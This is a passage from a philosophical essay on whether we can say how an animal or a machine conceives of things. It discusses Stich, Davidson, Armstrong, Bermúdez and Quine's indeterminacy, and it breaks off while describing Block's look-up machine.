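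## Whether we can say how an animal conceives of a thing

Fido sees his owner bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes to the exact spot and paws at the ground. Most people would explain this by saying that he believes there is a meaty bone buried there and wants to get it. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, used this case to examine whether the words after "believes that" can ever be right for a dog. Read de re, the report seems acceptable, because it only identifies the bone and the place. A de dicto report that captures how Fido thinks of them is much harder to find.

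### Davidson's argument from intensionality

Suppose the bone is next to a potted rose, ten paces from the back door. Fido may believe that there is a bone beside the rose, or that there is something to gnaw ten paces from the door, or that the thing his owner was carrying is under the loose soil. These reports describe the same situation and each explains the pawing, but they are not interchangeable as accounts of what Fido thinks. Philosophers call such reports *intensional*, which here means the same as Quine's "opaque".

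With a person, we can usually choose among such reports by asking. Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that we have no principled way to choose with a dog. He thought that unless we can interpret some of a creature's behaviour as speech, we lack the evidence for "the fine distinctions we are used to making in attribution of thought" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

John Searle and Colin McGinn took Davidson to be arguing that dogs have no thoughts, based on the principle that a creature thinks only if we can verify what it thinks. They replied that failing to prove what a dog thinks doesn't prove that it thinks nothing. But Davidson said he was not relying on any such principle. On the encyclopedia's reading, he only meant to undermine our confidence in de dicto reports about animals.

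Even this weaker argument requires that no behaviour short of speech favours one report over another. A single bout of pawing does not, but other things Fido might do would. If his owner moves the rose across the yard while Fido is indoors, he should dig in the wrong place if he located the bone by the rose, and in the right place if he went by distance and direction from the door. Davidson could answer that every such test leaves further candidates, since a dog who digs by the moved rose might have been looking for a rose, a thorny thing or a particular smell. Behaviour can therefore rule out some of the reports, but it may never leave only one.

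### Armstrong's canine concepts

David Armstrong had already discussed a dog and a buried bone in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). He granted that a dog lacks our concepts of bones and burying, and asked whether talk of its beliefs might therefore be "concealed nonsense". He answered, in a passage Stich quotes at length, by proposing that we treat our reports about animals as de re. He still thought de dicto reports were more fundamental, because they give the actual content of a belief.

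His worked example is a dog who believes that his master is at the door. Armstrong gives the belief the form R(a,b), where each letter stands for one of the dog's own concepts:

- *a* picks out the same individual as our phrase "the dog's master".
- *b* picks out the same thing as our phrase "the door".
- *R* applies to the same pairs of things as our word "at", or to much the same pairs.

In Fido's case, *a* would pick out the bone, *b* the spot, and *R* the relation of being buried at. The dog at the door might think of the man as the one who brings the food rather than as his master. The letters are placeholders for concepts we can't yet describe, and Armstrong warned that describing them might take "generations of work by animal psychologists".

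Armstrong therefore accepts that we cannot now give the de dicto report, but he attributes this to ordinary ignorance. He also assumes that there are canine concepts to discover. In *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, Andrews and Radenovic question the common view that a belief has to be a representation. If it doesn't have to be one, Fido could have beliefs even if nothing in his head corresponds to *a*, *b* or *R*.

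### Stich's reply

Stich thought Armstrong had failed to solve a real dilemma. Explanations by belief and desire seem to work about as well for dogs as for people. A man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator, and hours later, while eating salty potato chips, he gets a beer. It is hard to imagine an explanation that leaves out his belief about the beer, and with a few changes the story could be about a dog. Dogs are related to us and behave much as we do, so it would be remarkable if beliefs explained our behaviour but not theirs.

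But Fido knows almost nothing about bones. He doesn't know where they come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He would accept a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya protein, and nobody could explain to him that it was fake. We would not say that a person this ignorant, and this unable to learn better, had beliefs about bones, so it seems wrong to say that Fido does, and he understands meat, yards and burying no better.

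#### Substituting predicates

Stich's less serious objection to Armstrong concerns English. A de re report allows us to replace names and descriptions, but Armstrong needs to replace predicates as well, because the dog's concept *R* only has to apply to the same cases as our predicate. He therefore has to allow inferences of this form:

- S believes that a is P.
- All and only the things that are P are Q.
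- So S believes that a is Q.

Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman will audit his class. Suppose also that, by coincidence, the people who will audit the class are exactly the people who have witnessed the birth of a giant panda in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes that the chairman has witnessed the birth of a giant panda. So our ordinary reports about Fido can't work the way Armstrong describes.

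Armstrong could reply by inventing the verb he needs, and Stich defines one for him. The *extension* of a predicate is the set of things it applies to. With that term, the definition is roughly:

S believes* that R(a₁, …, aₙ) if and only if S believes, de dicto, that R′(a₁′, …, aₙ′), for some terms a₁′, …, aₙ′ that denote the same things as a₁, …, aₙ and some predicate R′ with the same or nearly the same extension as R.

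Jones does believe* that the chairman has witnessed the birth of a giant panda. Fido believes* that the thing in the ground is a bone if he has a concept that applies to roughly the things we call bones. The verb solves the problem about English, but a report using it is true only if some de dicto report is also true. Armstrong's proposal requires such a de dicto report to exist, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

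#### A complete list of triggers

Stich's main objection is that no amount of research could supply the missing report. Suppose that Fido will do all his tricks for a bone but rejects dog biscuits and table scraps. After years of work, psychologists discover that he responds to an object if and only if it has a complicated mixture of shapes, textures, colours and surface molecules, which they list as properties P₁ to Pₙ.

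Now somebody puts such a bone in front of Fido, and he tenses with anticipation. "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him" is still wrong, because he knows nothing about bones. "Fido believes that there is an object in front of him with properties P₁ to Pₙ" is worse, because it credits him with knowledge of geometry and organic chemistry. Stich argues that we can state the content of a belief only when its owner has a broad network of related beliefs that largely matches our own. Fido has no such network, so learning more about him would not let us state the content of his belief.

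The list also brings back the disjunction problem, a weakness Stich does not discuss. He counts any object that sets off the response as falling under Fido's concept. The soya-coated plastic bone sets it off, so on this count Fido makes no mistake when he takes it for one of the things he likes. Millikan could shorten the list by asking which of these objects nourished dogs, but it would still be in our vocabulary and not Fido's.

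Armstrong could also deny that content has to be something like a sentence. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a University of Toronto dissertation, recommends theories that do not treat it that way, including Robert Stalnaker's possible-worlds semantics, in which the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds where the belief is true. A scientist could use the chemical list to specify that set without implying that Fido knows any chemistry, just as she could give his position in degrees of latitude without implying that he knows any geography. But this method cannot distinguish ways of conceiving that fit exactly the same worlds. "There is a bone here" and "There are undetached parts of a bone here" are true in the same worlds, so they would have the same content, although they divide the world into different things.

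#### Beliefs that nobody can state

Armstrong allowed that if we can't say what a dog believes, talk of its beliefs might be nonsense. Stich thought this conceded too much. Some future scientist may teach her students a theory so unlike anything we know that we have no words for it, yet it would be perverse to say that she doesn't believe it.

Stich concluded that our ordinary notion of belief combines a structure, in which beliefs arise from perception and inference and join with desires to produce action, with a content that we can express. The two go together in the people around us, so we never have to ask which of them matters. But Stich argued that there may be organisms or automata that have the whole structure of belief and a "belief store" organised in a way arbitrarily different from ours. The ontology of such a system might not match ours at any point.

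Stich saw problems both with calling an animal's states beliefs and with refusing to. We normally say when a belief is true by repeating its content, as in "Jones's belief that p is true if and only if p." If nobody can state the content, Stich thought, the belief has no truth value. The notion of rationality then becomes hard to apply too, because good inference is supposed to lead from truths to truths. But if only states whose content we can express are beliefs, then whether a state is a belief depends on how much its owner resembles us. No serious science of behaviour could use such a category, even for humans.

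He concluded that the question has no answer because the ordinary concept does not settle it. He paraphrased his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He expected that anyone who revised the concept for scientific use would drop content first.

The argument is weakest where it concludes that a state has no truth value because we can't state its content. The future scientist's theory is presumably true or false, even though we can't say what would make it true. If so, Fido's state could also be true or false, even if we can't put into words how he conceives of the bone. This removes much of the reason not to call such states beliefs.

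### Holism and de re reports

Armstrong assumed that a report could at least identify what the dog's belief is about. Davidson's argument from *holism*, the view that a belief's content depends on its place among many others, puts this in doubt too. In *Thought and Talk* Davidson wrote that before anything can be the subject matter of a belief, there must be "endless true beliefs" about it. His example was the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. We identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool bodies that circle a very hot star. If someone believes none of this, Davidson asked, is it certain that he is thinking about the earth? He left the question open because he thought the doubt was enough to make his point.

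The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to Fido and the cat in the tree. If Fido has a belief about a cat, he should also believe that cats are solid objects, last through various changes, are alive and move about freely. He need not have any particular one of these beliefs, but unless he has many like them, we have no reason to say that his belief is about the cat rather than its surface, a stage in its history or its undetached parts, which are similar to the rabbit parts in Quine's discussion of translation. Davidson held that only speech could give us grounds for attributing so many general beliefs to an animal. If he was right, we are no more entitled to say that Fido has a belief about the bone than that he thinks of it as a bone.

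Stich required the background beliefs to overlap with ours, rather than to be true, as Davidson had required. He pointed out that someone who had no false beliefs but lacked most of ours would be just as hard to interpret. The difference hardly matters for a dog, since Fido has too few beliefs on either view.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this kind of holism would also prevent two humans from having beliefs about the same thing, because no two people share all the same background beliefs. On this view, a vet and a four-year-old could not both believe that the cat is asleep. The objection would refute a holist who required identical backgrounds. But Davidson required only a large stock of true beliefs, and Stich only a network that largely matches ours, so both can say that the vet and the child share enough background beliefs to both believe this about the cat.

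They then need to say how much is enough, and neither does. A dog may expect a cat to run when he chases it, to come out on the far side of a hedge and to scratch if he corners it. This is far less than a vet knows, but holism alone doesn't show that it is too little. Kvart's partly causal account of reference would lower the requirement further. If contact with the bone helps to make Fido's belief a belief about the bone, less depends on his other beliefs.

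### Describing the animal's own concepts

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff (1997) thought we could justify de dicto reports in two steps. Scientists would first study what the animal discriminates under various conditions, then stipulate what the words in their reports mean, so that the words attribute no more than the evidence supports. They might introduce "chewbone" for whatever has properties P₁ to Pₙ and report that Fido believes there is a chewbone beside the rose. By stipulation, the word implies nothing about skeletons or chemistry, which deals with Stich's complaint that every available sentence credits Fido with too much.

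Ordinary words do not let us say how an animal conceives of a thing. Hans-Johann Glock's *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000) defends a position between denying that animals think and holding that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. Glock argues that we can ascribe simple thoughts to animals, but that the language we use to do so has conceptual connections that go beyond the behaviour we are describing. The invented word "chewbone" has no such connections, but it tells us only as much as the experiments behind it. If they show only which things Fido responds to, the word is just a short name for a list of those things. To find out how he conceives of a chewbone, the experiments would also have to show what he expects of one, and whether he treats a bone he has seen and a bone he has smelled as the same bone.

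#### Bermúdez's success semantics

José Luis Bermúdez offered a more systematic method in his book *Thinking without Words* (2003). His first task, which he takes up in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures: Toward an Ontology* (Bermúdez, 2003), is to find out how a creature "carves up" its world into separate individuals. He started from *success semantics*, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's suggestion in 1927 that a chicken's belief that a certain type of caterpillar is poisonous amounts to its avoiding such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez* (Butterfill, 2004) quotes a later version, in which the content of a belief is the condition that would have to hold for the desires associated with it to be satisfied.

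Fido, for example, wants something to gnaw and digs beside the rose. His digging will satisfy that desire only if there is something to gnaw there, so he believes that there is. The method also needs an account of desire. Bermúdez identified what a creature wants with the state of affairs that would, in the right way, end the behaviour the desire causes. If Fido stops digging once he has the bone, he wanted the bone.

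This still leaves many candidates, as Bermúdez recognised. Fido's digging succeeds if there is a bone in the ground, and equally if there are undetached bone parts there. In a companion chapter, *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures: Modes of Presentation*, Bermúdez (2003) treats settling the ontology as only the first stage, because the condition for success is a state of affairs that remains the same however anyone thinks of it. To explain what the creature does, we also need to know how it apprehends that state of affairs.

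According to Carruthers's review of the book, Bermúdez used evidence about navigation to separate different ways of apprehending things. Carruthers's own examples suggest how that could work. The Tunisian desert ant can wander as much as a hundred metres over featureless ground, then head straight back to its nest, because it tracks the distances it travels and the angles of its turns. Birds and mammals can also navigate by landmarks. Both methods may lead to the same place, but they should produce different errors. Moving a landmark misleads an animal that relies on it, while carrying an animal elsewhere misleads one that relies on tracking its distances and turns. The experiment with the potted rose uses this difference. We could learn from the result something about how Fido thinks of the place, and not merely which place his belief is about.

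#### Fodor's criticism

Fodor also reviewed the book, in the London Review of Books, and attacked its account of desire. Getting food ends an animal's hunger but may not end its search for food, because the animal may also intend to hoard. Around 1950 the psychologist Clark Hull had defined a drive as something whose satisfaction ends the behaviour it causes. Critics pointed out that eating salted peanuts satisfies the desire to eat them, yet makes people want more. If Fido digs up the bone and carries on digging, it doesn't follow that he wanted something other than a bone. Bermúdez could reply that the behaviour must end "in the right way", but he would then have to explain what the right way is without relying on what the animal wants.

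Fodor also objected to the demand for "operational criteria", or rules for telling from behaviour when a creature has a given thought. In his view, what Fido believes does not depend on whether we can find out, just as the truth of string theory depends on whether there are strings, not on whether anyone can test for them. He favoured the hypothesis that thinking consists of inferences in an inner *language of thought*, and saw no good reason to restrict it to adult humans. If dogs have such a language, there is a fact about which inner symbols Fido uses for the bone.

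This is a good reply to the argument that dogs have no thoughts because we can't tell what the thoughts are. It is less useful for writing down what Fido believes. Even if a scientist found Fido's inner symbols, she would have to translate them into English, and she would again face Stich's question about whether any English sentence fits.

As Butterfill explains, success semantics is probably too crude for human thought, and Bermúdez meant it only for creatures whose thinking is more limited. Consequently, as Carruthers notes, the content Bermúdez gives to animal thoughts differs in kind from the content of ours, so "believes" would mean something different in a report about Fido than in a report about Ralph. Butterfill doubts that language should mark the division between the two kinds of thought. Explaining a person's thoughts by the sentences she understands helps only if we know what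 it is to understand a sentence, and he thinks this is no clearer than what it is to have a thought.

### Starzak and Newen's criteria

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen say the case against animal belief rests on two assumptions: that we may say an animal has beliefs only if we can say which beliefs it has, and that we can never say which. They reject both. They read Stich as a sceptic about the evidence, although he insisted that the problem was not a lack of information about animals.

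They argue against the demand to say which beliefs an animal has, on the grounds that the evidence for belief comes from patterns of behaviour. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, so anyone who knows that an ant has detected the smell can predict what it will do. The piping plover, a ground-nesting bird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its young. It can learn which people are dangerous, but this learning changes only what sets off the display. A belief, by contrast, does not lead to any one action. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach because he wants a tan, or stay at home because he is worried about skin cancer.

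Starzak and Newen, following Kim Sterelny, call such a state *decoupled* from particular responses. Fido's state would be fairly decoupled if he dug when he was hungry, left the spot alone when he was full and guarded it when another dog came near. We could observe all this without deciding whether he thinks of the object as a "bone" or as "something to gnaw". Decoupling comes in degrees, even within a species. A vervet monkey's representation of a predator leads to a particular kind of escape, but vervets use what they know about social relations in many ways.

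Starzak and Newen set three conditions for belief:

- The animal has informational states that are sufficiently decoupled from its wants, and these can combine with one another and with different wants.
- The states have some internal structure, typically with parts that represent objects, properties or substances.
- The animal is sensitive to new information, can group it by object or type of situation, and adjusts its states to fit.

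Of these, the requirement of structure reveals most about how an animal conceives of something. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex could classify one object by its colour, its shape and its material, so there is reason to say he represented it as red and as wooden, and not just as a familiar thing. Starzak and Newen also describe rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm in the morning, they will find chocolate in another at midday. Starzak and Newen attribute to them a belief with just that content, whose parts are a type of food, a place and a time. But a rat might represent the time as midday or as a few hours after the morning's food, and experimenters would have to vary the interval to find out which.

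Starzak and Newen argue against the claim that we can never say which beliefs an animal has, on the grounds that our reports of people's beliefs are approximate too. In an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, a small boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school. His mother says he thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Her report explains the crying, even though Davy doesn't know his teacher's name.

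The example supports Armstrong's claim that a de re report can explain behaviour, but it is weaker support for the idea that we can say how an animal conceives of things. The mother's report explains Davy's behaviour because listeners will assume he is thinking of Ms Sanchez as his new teacher. If he had also met her at a party, liked her and failed to recognise her in the classroom, his mother would have to specify which way of thinking about her she meant. Listeners can't work out Fido's way of thinking about the bone so easily.

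Starzak and Newen reply that we understand a belief report relative to the abilities of the believer's group or species. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't imply that she can define "uncle", but the report still explains why she is painting him a picture. "Fido believes that there is a bone beside the rose" can likewise describe the kind of belief about a bone that a dog can have. How much this adds to the de re report depends on what the listener knows about dogs. A listener who knows that Fido would be just as pleased with soya-coated plastic will learn something about how he conceives of the bone, but one who doesn't know this will probably imagine that Fido thinks of it much as we do.

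## Whether any amount of behaviour could settle a system's ontology

Moving the potted rose would show whether Fido uses it to find his bone, but not how he conceives of it. Someone who concludes from this that behaviour can never settle how an animal or a machine divides up the world might be making either of two quite different claims.

A modest claim is *underdetermination*, which here means that the behaviour we have observed fits more than one ontology. More observation might settle which one the system has. A far stronger claim is that everything a system does, and everything it would do in any circumstances, fits more than one ontology. Someone who accepts the stronger claim can still say that facts inside the system determine which ontology it has. Or they can follow Quine and say that nothing does, a position philosophers call *indeterminacy*.

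### A count and a single digit

Suppose two programs detect clicks. COUNT stores a number, initially 0, and adds 1 to it at each click. PARITY stores a single digit, also initially 0, and flips it between 0 and 1 at each click. When we ask "Odd or even?", COUNT divides its number by 2 and checks the remainder, while PARITY reads out its digit, with 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd".

The programs give the same answer however many clicks there are, so no series of trials with this question will distinguish them. Both answer "even" before the first click. Each click changes the count from even to odd or back and flips PARITY's digit, so if the answers match before a click, they match after it. Yet COUNT is in different states after five clicks and after seven, while PARITY is in the same state after both. If we credit them with ontologies at all, COUNT's includes the whole numbers and PARITY's includes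 only two conditions.

The question "How many?" distinguishes COUNT from PARITY. After seven clicks, COUNT answers "7", while PARITY can only guess among the odd numbers. Our earlier question left the ontology unsettled only because it was too narrow.

But suppose an engineer disconnects only COUNT's answer to "How many?" COUNT still stores the number, but it now gives the same answer as PARITY to every question that either can answer. Other evidence might reveal the difference. If COUNT's stored number stops increasing at 255, COUNT will wrongly answer "odd" after 256 clicks, while PARITY will be right. We could also try to teach both programs to ring a bell at every fourth click. COUNT already stores the information needed for this, which PARITY lacks. If a sceptic stipulated that COUNT had unlimited memory and that neither program could be taught anything new, we would have to look inside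 the programs to tell them apart.

*Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (Curry, 2023) describes a nineteenth-century dispute between two biologists about how dogs think of food. George Romanes credited dogs with general ideas of what is good for eating and what is not, apart from any particular food. C. Lloyd Morgan replied that dogs need only recognise particular things as good for eating to do everything they do with food. The two accounts predict the same behaviour towards food, but only Romanes's includes edibility in the dog's ontology as a property that the dog can consider separately. Morgan chose the less demanding account because he knew of no independent evidence for the other. He was following a policy for choosing between accounts when the evidence can't decide, so his choice doesn't show that dogs lack the general idea.

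### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people who visualise an object use an inner picture or a set of abstract propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that they could not settle this from behaviour. An experiment can test a representation only together with the processes that operate on it, so a theorist who changes the representation can change the processes to keep the same predictions.

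Anderson divided any theory of this kind into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state I. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal state into a response. Now suppose that a function f pairs each of the theory's internal states with exactly one state in a rival theory, and that some computable procedure reverses f. We can then define the rival's processes as follows:

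- E\*(S) = f(E(S))
- T\*(f(I)) = f(T(I))
- D\*(f(I)) = D(I)

The rival goes through one state for each state in the original theory, in the same order, and ends with the same response. If each step also takes as long as the corresponding step in the original, the reaction times match too.

For example, suppose COUNT stores 7 as the binary numeral 111, and a third program, TALLY, stores it as seven strokes. The function f turns each numeral into that many strokes. COUNT handles a click by binary addition, and TALLY by adding a stroke. The two can give the same answers to any question about the clicks. PARITY cannot mimic COUNT in this way because it fails the requirement in Anderson's proof that he called *preservation of internal distinctions*. PARITY has one state for both five and seven clicks, so the number cannot be recovered from that state.

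Anderson's own illustration was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard (1973), in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. They generally took longer the further the letter was from upright. On the picture theory, a grid of ones and zeros records which squares the letter fills. A process turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. On the propositional theory, a list of statements gives the letter's line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the letter's orientation. A process changes the recorded orientation by the same small angle at each step. If each step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps on either theory. Anderson thought a slowly changing angle was no more arbitrary than a slowly turning picture.

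These theories differ in the parts they assign to a letter as well as in format. The list of strokes has an item for the sloping leg of an R, while the grid of squares has only the squares that lie along it. Two people could therefore match in all their answers and reaction times even if one divided the letter into strokes and the other into squares.

Anderson did not think this made theories of imagery untestable. Any particular combination of representation and process can make a false prediction, and refuting it also refutes every equivalent combination. He also thought that parsimony and efficiency might be grounds for deciding whether people have one code for everything or separate codes for words and pictures. But he concluded that only decisive physiological data could establish what an internal representation is like. He thought it would be unreasonable to doubt the grid if someone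 opened the brain and found a grid of activity that matched the shape of the object, though he did not expect anyone to find one.

#### Replies from timing, complexity and generality

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) denied that Anderson's theorem supported Anderson's conclusions. The fallacies he alleged included assuming that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. He held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

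The objection has some force against Anderson's use of the theorem. Anderson took it as generally agreed that propositions can capture all the information in a picture. That is plausible for an exhaustive description, such as a list of every filled square, but it isn't true of "The cat is on the mat", which fits pictures with the cat on the left or on the right. Someone who had stored only that sentence could not say later where on the mat the cat was. The theorem therefore protects only propositional theories with very full descriptions, not those on which people remember just the gist.

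Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 and was still arguing the point nine years later. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, compares two theories that both correctly predict when a person will respond. One calculates the time from an equation. In the other, the time corresponds to the number of operations the person's mind performs. He says any psychologist would prefer the second, even though the predictions are the same.

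We can see why with COUNT and TALLY. To find out whether a number is odd, COUNT looks only at the last binary digit, so 7,000 takes no longer than 7. TALLY crosses off strokes in pairs, which takes 3 crossings for 7 and 3,500 for 7,000. An engineer could make COUNT equally slow by adding a pause that lengthens with the number. But the pause wouldn't help find the answer, and she would have to copy its length from TALLY. She would also have to add separate pauses for other tasks, such as halving a number, that TALLY does slowly because it works with strokes. A theory that predicts the times on many tasks from one set of operations has better support than one that needs a new adjustment for each task.

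Pylyshyn calls behaviourally equivalent theories *weakly equivalent*, and reserves *strong equivalence* for theories that also agree on how the system produces its behaviour. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, illustrates the difference with Owen Flanagan's example of two programs. One computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the other replaces the final n with (2n − n). They give the same output for every n, and Flanagan was willing to accept either as an explanation of a computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about the states the computer goes through.

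However, strong equivalence as Buller defines it does not rule out Anderson's rival theories. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent, each intermediate state in one corresponds to exactly one state in the other, and the transitions correspond too. Anderson built his rivals to have this property. He shared the feeling that when the operations match this closely, the difference between the theories is almost meaningless. To distinguish them, Pylyshyn needs more than this correspondence, so he appeals to a system's *functional architecture*, roughly the basic operations it can perform without breaking them into smaller ones. If the brain can adjust an angle in one operation but needs thousands to turn a grid, the two theories of letter rotation differ in how many operations they require, even though their states correspond.

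But we can't infer the basic operations directly from reaction times. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg (1966) that Buller describes, people saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. This suggests that people search the whole list even after they have found the digit. Buller takes this as a warning against assuming that the brain uses the most efficient procedure, which weakens Anderson's appeal to efficiency. People may not even search the list one digit at a time. Anderson cites work by James Townsend (1974) on the difficulty of telling a serial process from a parallel one. If people compare all the digits at once, and each comparison is slower when there are more digits, the reaction times can match those of a serial search.

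Buller concludes that timing can help us choose between procedures only if each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain process, so psychologists must study the procedures and the brain together. This would not trouble Pylyshyn, who holds that a well-defined claim about the steps inside a system is true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it. Anderson answered both of his critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). Although he and Pylyshyn disagreed, both thought there was something inside the head to discover.

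### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Quine did not think that looking inside a system would help settle its ontology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* summarises his thought experiment from *Word and Object* (1960), in which a linguist meets people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a local person says "Gavagai!", and the linguist provisionally writes down "Lo, a rabbit!" She can test this translation by asking "Gavagai?" with and without rabbits present and noting when people agree.

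The linguist's tests support a translation of the whole sentence, but they don't establish what the word "gavagai" applies to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a stage in the rabbit's history. She can't settle the question by pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

She might point to the ear and then to the foot, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the answer is yes, the word seems to apply to the whole rabbit, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But first she has to know which local expression means "is the same as". If the expression she used means "belongs with", the answer should also be yes if "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts, since the ear belongs with the foot. She can therefore write two translation manuals that each fit everything the speakers say. The trick resembles Anderson's,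 because a change in one place makes up for a change in another.

According to the encyclopedia, Quine applied the same reasoning to whole sentences. The evidence bears on a translation manual as a whole, so the linguist can change her translation of one sentence and compensate elsewhere in the manual. He concluded that there is "no fact of the matter" about what speakers mean. Someone who thinks there are facts about meaning beyond what speakers do and are disposed to do will reject this conclusion and take the argument to show at most that behaviour leaves the ontology open.

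### Permuting what the words refer to

The manuals for "gavagai" imply different numbers of things in front of the linguist, since one rabbit has many parts. Quine's later argument from *proxy functions* keeps the number the same. A proxy function assigns every object a substitute, and no two objects share one. In one of his examples, the substitute for a thing is everything in the universe except that thing. If we reinterpret "rabbit" to apply to the substitutes for rabbits, "Fido" to name Fido's substitute, and every other word in the same way, all the true sentences stay true.

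Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), but he shuffled the existing objects. The shuffle is easy to carry out on a domain with only two objects, Tom the cat and an oak he has climbed. On the ordinary interpretation, "Tom" refers to Tom and "Oak" to the oak. "Is a cat" applies to Tom, and "is up" applies to the pair (Tom, the oak), in that order. If we swap the two objects everywhere, "Tom" refers to the oak and "Oak" to Tom, "is a cat" applies to the oak, and "is up" applies to the pair (the oak, Tom).

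| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Tom is a cat. | True: Tom is the thing "is a cat" applies to. | True: the oak is the thing "is a cat" applies to. |
| Oak is a cat. | False: "is a cat" does not apply to the oak. | False: "is a cat" does not apply to Tom. |
| Tom is up Oak. | True: "is up" applies to (Tom, the oak). | True: "is up" applies to (the oak, Tom). |
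| Oak is up Tom. | False: "is up" does not apply to (the oak, Tom). | False: "is up" does not apply to (Tom, the oak). |
| Something is a cat. | True, because of Tom. | True, because of the oak. |
| Everything is a cat. | False, because of the oak. | False, because of Tom. |

The result holds for any sentence in this language and for a domain of any size. Let π be the swap. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to the members of a set P now applies to π(y) for each y in P. Because π never sends two objects to the same place, the predicate now applies to π(x) if and only if x is in P. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and the same reasoning covers predicates with several places and statements of identity. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values too, because these depend only on the truth values of their parts. So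 do sentences with "some" and "every", because π covers the whole domain.

One might object that "Tom is a cat" could still change its truth value in some other possible situation. Putnam blocked this by letting the reinterpretation depend on the situation. He defined "cat\*" and "mat\*" in three cases:

- If some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, the cats\* are the cherries and the mats\* are the trees.
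- If some cat is on some mat and no cherry is on any tree, the cats\* are the cats and the mats\* are the mats.
- If no cat is on any mat, the cats\* are the cherries and the mats\* are the quarks.

"A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true in exactly the same possible situations as "A cat is on a mat", since no cherry is ever on a quark. We therefore could not tell which of the two a person meant from her willingness to accept the sentence in any situation.

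This puts even de re reports in doubt, because the swap turns beliefs about Tom into beliefs about the oak. The obvious reply is that "Tom" refers to Tom because Tom, not the oak, causes people to use the name. Putnam answered that the word "causes" belongs to our language too, so we can reinterpret it along with the rest. David Lewis objected in 1984 that the proposal is that reference must fit the actual causes, not merely that we must accept a sentence about causes. Lewis seems to be right. But a causal condition helps the linguist less, because the light reaching her eye from a rabbit is the same light that reaches it from the rabbit's surface parts.

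### Evans on predication

Gareth Evans argued in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that the linguist had overlooked how speakers combine words. In rough outline, suppose she has found a word that seems to mean "white". The speakers agree to "White gavagai?" when a rabbit is white all over, and disagree when a brown rabbit has one white foot. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts, the white foot would be a white gavagai, and the speakers should have agreed in the second case too.

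The linguist can save the deviant translation by taking the speakers' word for "white" to mean "part of a white animal". That fails when they talk about white huts, so she tries "part of a white whole". But they also say that the brown rabbit has a white foot, and the foot is part of a brown whole. So the word has to mean one thing with "gavagai" and another with "foot". If "gavagai" applies to whole rabbits, "white" can mean white throughout, and the linguist can predict what the speakers will say about combinations they have never heard.

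According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson also used the logical structure of sentences to address what there is, and argued in this way that events are particular things. "Jones buttered the toast slowly at midnight" entails that Jones buttered the toast. On Davidson's analysis, the longer sentence means that there was an event that was a buttering of the toast by Jones, was slow and happened at midnight. The shorter sentence follows because it omits the last two conditions. If he is right, anyone who draws such inferences treats events as things that have properties, whether or not she has a word for "event".

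Evans's argument gives us a good reason to interpret the speakers as talking about rabbits rather than rabbit parts, but it doesn't rule out an ingenious translation manual that fits their behaviour using rabbit parts. A follower of Quine can accept that such a manual is ugly and ask why that would make it false. Evans can reply that he wants to explain how speakers understand new sentences, and that a list of exceptions explains very little. Pylyshyn gives much the same reason for rejecting the theory that merely calculates reaction times.

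Proxy functions and permutations, by contrast, change "white" in the same way wherever it occurs, so they require no exceptions and leave the patterns of predication unchanged. One can object that an interpretation in terms of everything except the rabbit has to mention the rabbit first, but this objection concerns only simplicity. The argument also applies only to a subject that combines terms, and the frog's state F has no parts that we could try in new combinations. Experimenters who study infants have to use other evidence, such as whether a child extends a new word to things of the same shape or of the same substance.

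### Block's look-up machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) asks whether a system could have all the verbal behaviour of an intelligent speaker without any intelligence. Block imagines an hour-long typed conversation. People could type only finitely many strings in that time, so programmers with unlimited patience could list all the conversations in which the machine's side is sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on to the end of the hour.

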